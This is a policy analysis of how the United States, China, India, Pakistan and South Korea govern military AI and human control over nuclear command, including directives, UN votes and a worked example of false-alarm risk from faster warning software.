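The United States publishes more about its rules than the other four, which also makes it the easiest to criticise. Its main rule is the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them.

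The directive binds the whole department, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense points out. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that the directive's earlier version had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or those that did had received waivers.

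On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Pentagon must also review the directive every year after that to keep pace with the technology. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. NSPM-11 also replaced the October 2024 memorandum that contained the Biden administration's own prohibition on AI control of nuclear weapons. That prohibition remains in force only if NSPM-11 or an unpublished order repeats it.

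A week after the signing, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks to American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. The question was reasonable because the Pentagon had already told AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a committee vote does not bind the Pentagon.

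The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Planners want a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon also confirmed that staff used "advanced AI tools" to sift data and choose targets faster in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets by the time of the Singapore summit, but the Pentagon did not say how many of them the software had helped to select.

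Nuclear weapons have separate rules. In 2023 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. Congress eventually passed a milder measure, a statement of policy in its annual defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Auditors could have enforced a spending ban, whereas a statement of policy mostly conveys to officials what Congress wants. The statement also barely covers the software that informs the president before he or she gives an order.

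The commitment in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop covered that software. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the commitment to the Senate in March 2025. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) notes that the Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025 and, by early 2026, had neither renewed nor explicitly dropped the commitment.

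It is hard to say how much AI American nuclear command already uses. Cotton told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead. The Air Force's nuclear weapons centre names several command systems where AI could be useful, including the president's emergency voice conferences. The uses that Saalman documents best are further from a launch decision. For example, drones inspect the surface of B-52 bombers to speed up maintenance, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models.

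The Pentagon deliberately applies two standards, human control for nuclear decisions and human judgement for conventional weapons, because a guided missile usually flies to its target without human supervision. The distinction is sensible for a single missile but awkward for aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon. If AI helps to plan a B-52's mission, the standard may depend on which weapons the bomber is carrying, which an enemy cannot tell from radar.

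### China

China's most recent full statement is its arms control white paper of November 2025, which says that humans must take ultimate responsibility for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The official English version introduces the term "human primacy". The passage doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although Xi Jinping had joined Joe Biden a year earlier in endorsing human control over the decision to use them. Saalman sees the wording as a return to the vaguer language China used at the United Nations in 2021, and as a sign that its position may be changing.

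That may read too much into one phrase, since "relevant" systems could easily include nuclear ones and China has not withdrawn the 2024 statement. But Beijing can still decide later which systems it meant by the word. Elsewhere the white paper lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China wants for its nuclear forces. Commanders would find AI most useful for those functions, and the paper does not explain how human control would apply to them.

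China has banned the sale abroad of civilian drones for military purposes. Saalman's survey mentions no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon directive, though the Chinese armed forces may well have internal rules that outsiders have not seen.

There is better evidence of which AI systems the Chinese military is buying than of how it tests them. Yuan (2026) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that the armed forces treat AI as a key pillar of their plan to modernise by 2035. Saalman collects contracts and technical papers that show some of the steps. In 2020 a military unit reportedly ordered an AI platform to give early warning of cyber threats. Researchers at the air force's early warning academy have reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic missiles. In 2022 China put AI on an Earth observation satellite, which identified small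 objects with a reported precision of 95 per cent. Another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier.

Her evidence about the missiles themselves is weaker. According to the summary of her paper, China has integrated AI-enhanced functions into the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The supporting chapter says only that AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She found no discussion of AI in connection with China's submarine-launched missiles. The survey therefore supports claims about AI in sensors and data analysis much better than claims about AI in nuclear weapons.

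*AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), the record of a Singapore workshop, quotes a specialist who said that the Chinese military has practised with drone swarms and uses more drones in joint exercises. Another speaker, Zhang Qiaochu, said that China's foreign ministry wants the country to look like a responsible power and promotes AI governance, while the defence ministry is reluctant to discuss arms control for military AI. Foreign experts who persuade Chinese diplomats may therefore not change the defence ministry's position.

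### India, Pakistan and South Korea

India set up a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019, with a project agency to spread AI through the armed forces. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, lists automated air defence, AI-assisted surveillance and tests of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In October 2024 India's chief of defence staff launched guidelines for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, with criteria such as reliability, safety and transparency. These guidelines are the closest Indian equivalent to a testing rule, but they leave commanders more freedom than an order would.

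Indian officials rarely connect military AI with nuclear weapons. Saalman found that a 2022 defence ministry report on dozens of military uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Some of the technology is nevertheless linked to the nuclear forces. India's missile laboratory uses AI to streamline production of its Agni missiles, and India's nuclear-capable Rafale jets can carry equipment that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than before. Neither use puts software in charge of a weapon, but faster image processing could help India find Pakistani missile launchers, which would worry Pakistan even if a person still gave the order to fire.

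Pakistan's air force has its own AI research centres. In February 2026 it finished an exercise called Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft operated alongside strike drones and loitering munitions while the other side jammed and disrupted them. Official statements seldom describe real practice of this kind. The exercise trained the air force to fight faster. Khan describes what the two forces are buying and rehearsing, but not the tests the systems had to pass.

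She proposes that both countries adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defence. During an unclear alert, software that had started to engage one group of targets would need a second confirmation before adding others. Each air force could adopt the rule without a treaty and rehearse it in its next exercise. The second confirmation would add a few seconds' delay, which might let a real attacker through.

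South Korea has done more than the other Asian states covered here to promote international principles for military AI, through the summits it helped to found. It also has strong reasons to automate its own forces. Its supply of conscripts is shrinking quickly, and speakers at the Singapore workshop named demography as one influence on military AI in South Korea and Japan. The South Korean army has run a trial brigade with drones, robots and networked vehicles since 2022. The country's general AI law, one of the first in the world, took effect in January 2026 but exempts systems that serve only defence or national security. Any binding test for military AI must therefore come from the defence ministry's own rules.

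### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly held its first vote on AI in nuclear command. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* records that China, India and Pakistan abstained, and that North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

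Britain and France also voted no, despite their 2022 promise. They may have objected less to human control than to the resolution's scope, which covers entire command systems, from sensors to radios. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but a yes vote would have invited questions about software that the two governments prefer not to discuss.

The three abstentions are slightly more encouraging. China, India and Pakistan also did not oppose a separate resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia and North Korea were among the five that voted against it. Judging by these votes, Asia's three largest regional nuclear powers were more open than the United States to discussing military AI at the UN, though their armed forces have published much less about it.

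### How a warning tool can raise the risk

Suppose a missile would take 28 minutes to arrive, and a leader who wants to fire back before it lands must give the order by minute 20. A satellite detects a flash at minute 2. Analysts spend eight minutes studying it and checking other sources. By minute 9, a real missile would be high enough for radar to detect. The analysts report to the leader at minute 10, leaving ten minutes to decide.

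The armed forces then buy software that does the analysis in two minutes. A duty officer confirms its finding, and the leader is told at minute 4, which leaves sixteen minutes to decide instead of ten. A human still gives the order. Because an officer confirmed the warning, the system arguably meets even the stricter American standard, which covers the information used to make the decision.

With the software, the warning arrives five minutes before the missile has risen high enough for radar to confirm or contradict the satellite. The old warning relied on both kinds of sensor, so more false alarms will probably reach the leader.

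Some invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. Say the satellites detect 200 ambiguous flashes a year. If analysts wrongly pass on one in 1,000, the leader hears a false alarm about once every five years. If the software and the duty officer wrongly pass on one in 200, the leader hears one about every year. If the leader has a one in 1,000 chance of launching in response to each false alarm, the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch over ten years is about 0.2 per cent with the analysts and about 1 per cent with the software and the duty officer.

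The six extra minutes might make up for this, because the leader could use them to wait for the radar. The tool would reduce the overall risk if the extra time made a mistaken launch less than a fifth as likely. That depends on the procedure. If nobody may recommend a launch until a second sensor has confirmed the attack, the leader gains time and loses nothing. If commanders use the time to disperse missiles or prepare an earlier launch, the danger grows, and the other side may see those preparations and respond.

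A good program could also do better than the analysts. One that wrongly passed on a single flash in 5,000 would produce a false alarm only once every 25 years. But both the good program and the bad one satisfy the principle of human control. To tell them apart, a defence ministry has to measure how often each is wrong under conditions that resemble a crisis. It also has to decide what officers must do with the time a program saves.

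The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak could hold back any launch recommendation until radar data had arrived. The hardest part to design would be the exception needed in case an attacker had destroyed the radar.

### Why practice has not caught up

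Fear of falling behind is probably the most important reason. Su and colleagues warn that this fear may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, and the pattern already exists in conventional forces. Jinghan Zeng, a speaker at the Singapore workshop, described a cycle in which each American breakthrough alarms China, China speeds up its own development, and its progress then alarms Washington. According to the workshop's record, China was at first open to binding commitments on AI but grew more cautious as its rivalry with the United States intensified. NSPM-11 suggests Washington has drawn a similar conclusion.

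No government can check what its rival's software does, so restraint looks risky. A programmer can change a warning system's alarm threshold in minutes without any visible sign. Even an inspector allowed to examine the code could not be sure the same version was running the next day.

Vague terms also make it easier to promise restraint without practising it, and even the Pentagon's more precise directive has this problem. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people use the directive's categories of autonomy interchangeably. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a program could recommend every target in a campaign without undergoing the review required for a single autonomous drone. A warning tool like the one in the example is even further from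 most people's idea of a weapon.

Experts who worry about these problems also seldom meet the people who could fix them. Program managers write the requirements for new software, and testers decide whether it has passed, so an expert who wanted a limit on false alarms would have to get it into a contract or a test plan. Few dialogues seem to have tried this, though the American and Chinese group that met in Thailand in 2024 was at least drafting testing standards.

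### Safeguards that nobody has published

Armed forces may be more careful than their publications suggest. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, but said that the department's checks were not limited to those in Directive 3000.09 (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Most of the changes that followed the first American fail-safe review remain secret after more than thirty years. China, India and Pakistan disclose so little about nuclear command that their silence on AI safeguards is almost no evidence that they lack them.

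Commanders also have reasons of their own to be careful, which they understand without Track Two dialogue. A false warning could lead them to start a nuclear war by mistake, and a program that fails under jamming could leave them without information in a real one. It would be surprising if none of these states had unpublished tests or approval procedures for nuclear command.

The argument is weaker for conventional forces. They buy more software, replace it more often and feel more pressure to match a rival's speed. Some of their mistakes would also mainly harm other people, as when an air defence program shoots at the wrong aircraft. A secret safeguard can prevent an accident, but it does not reassure a rival. If Indian air defence had a pause-and-verify rule, Pakistani commanders who did not know about it would still have to plan for software that fires without pausing to verify.
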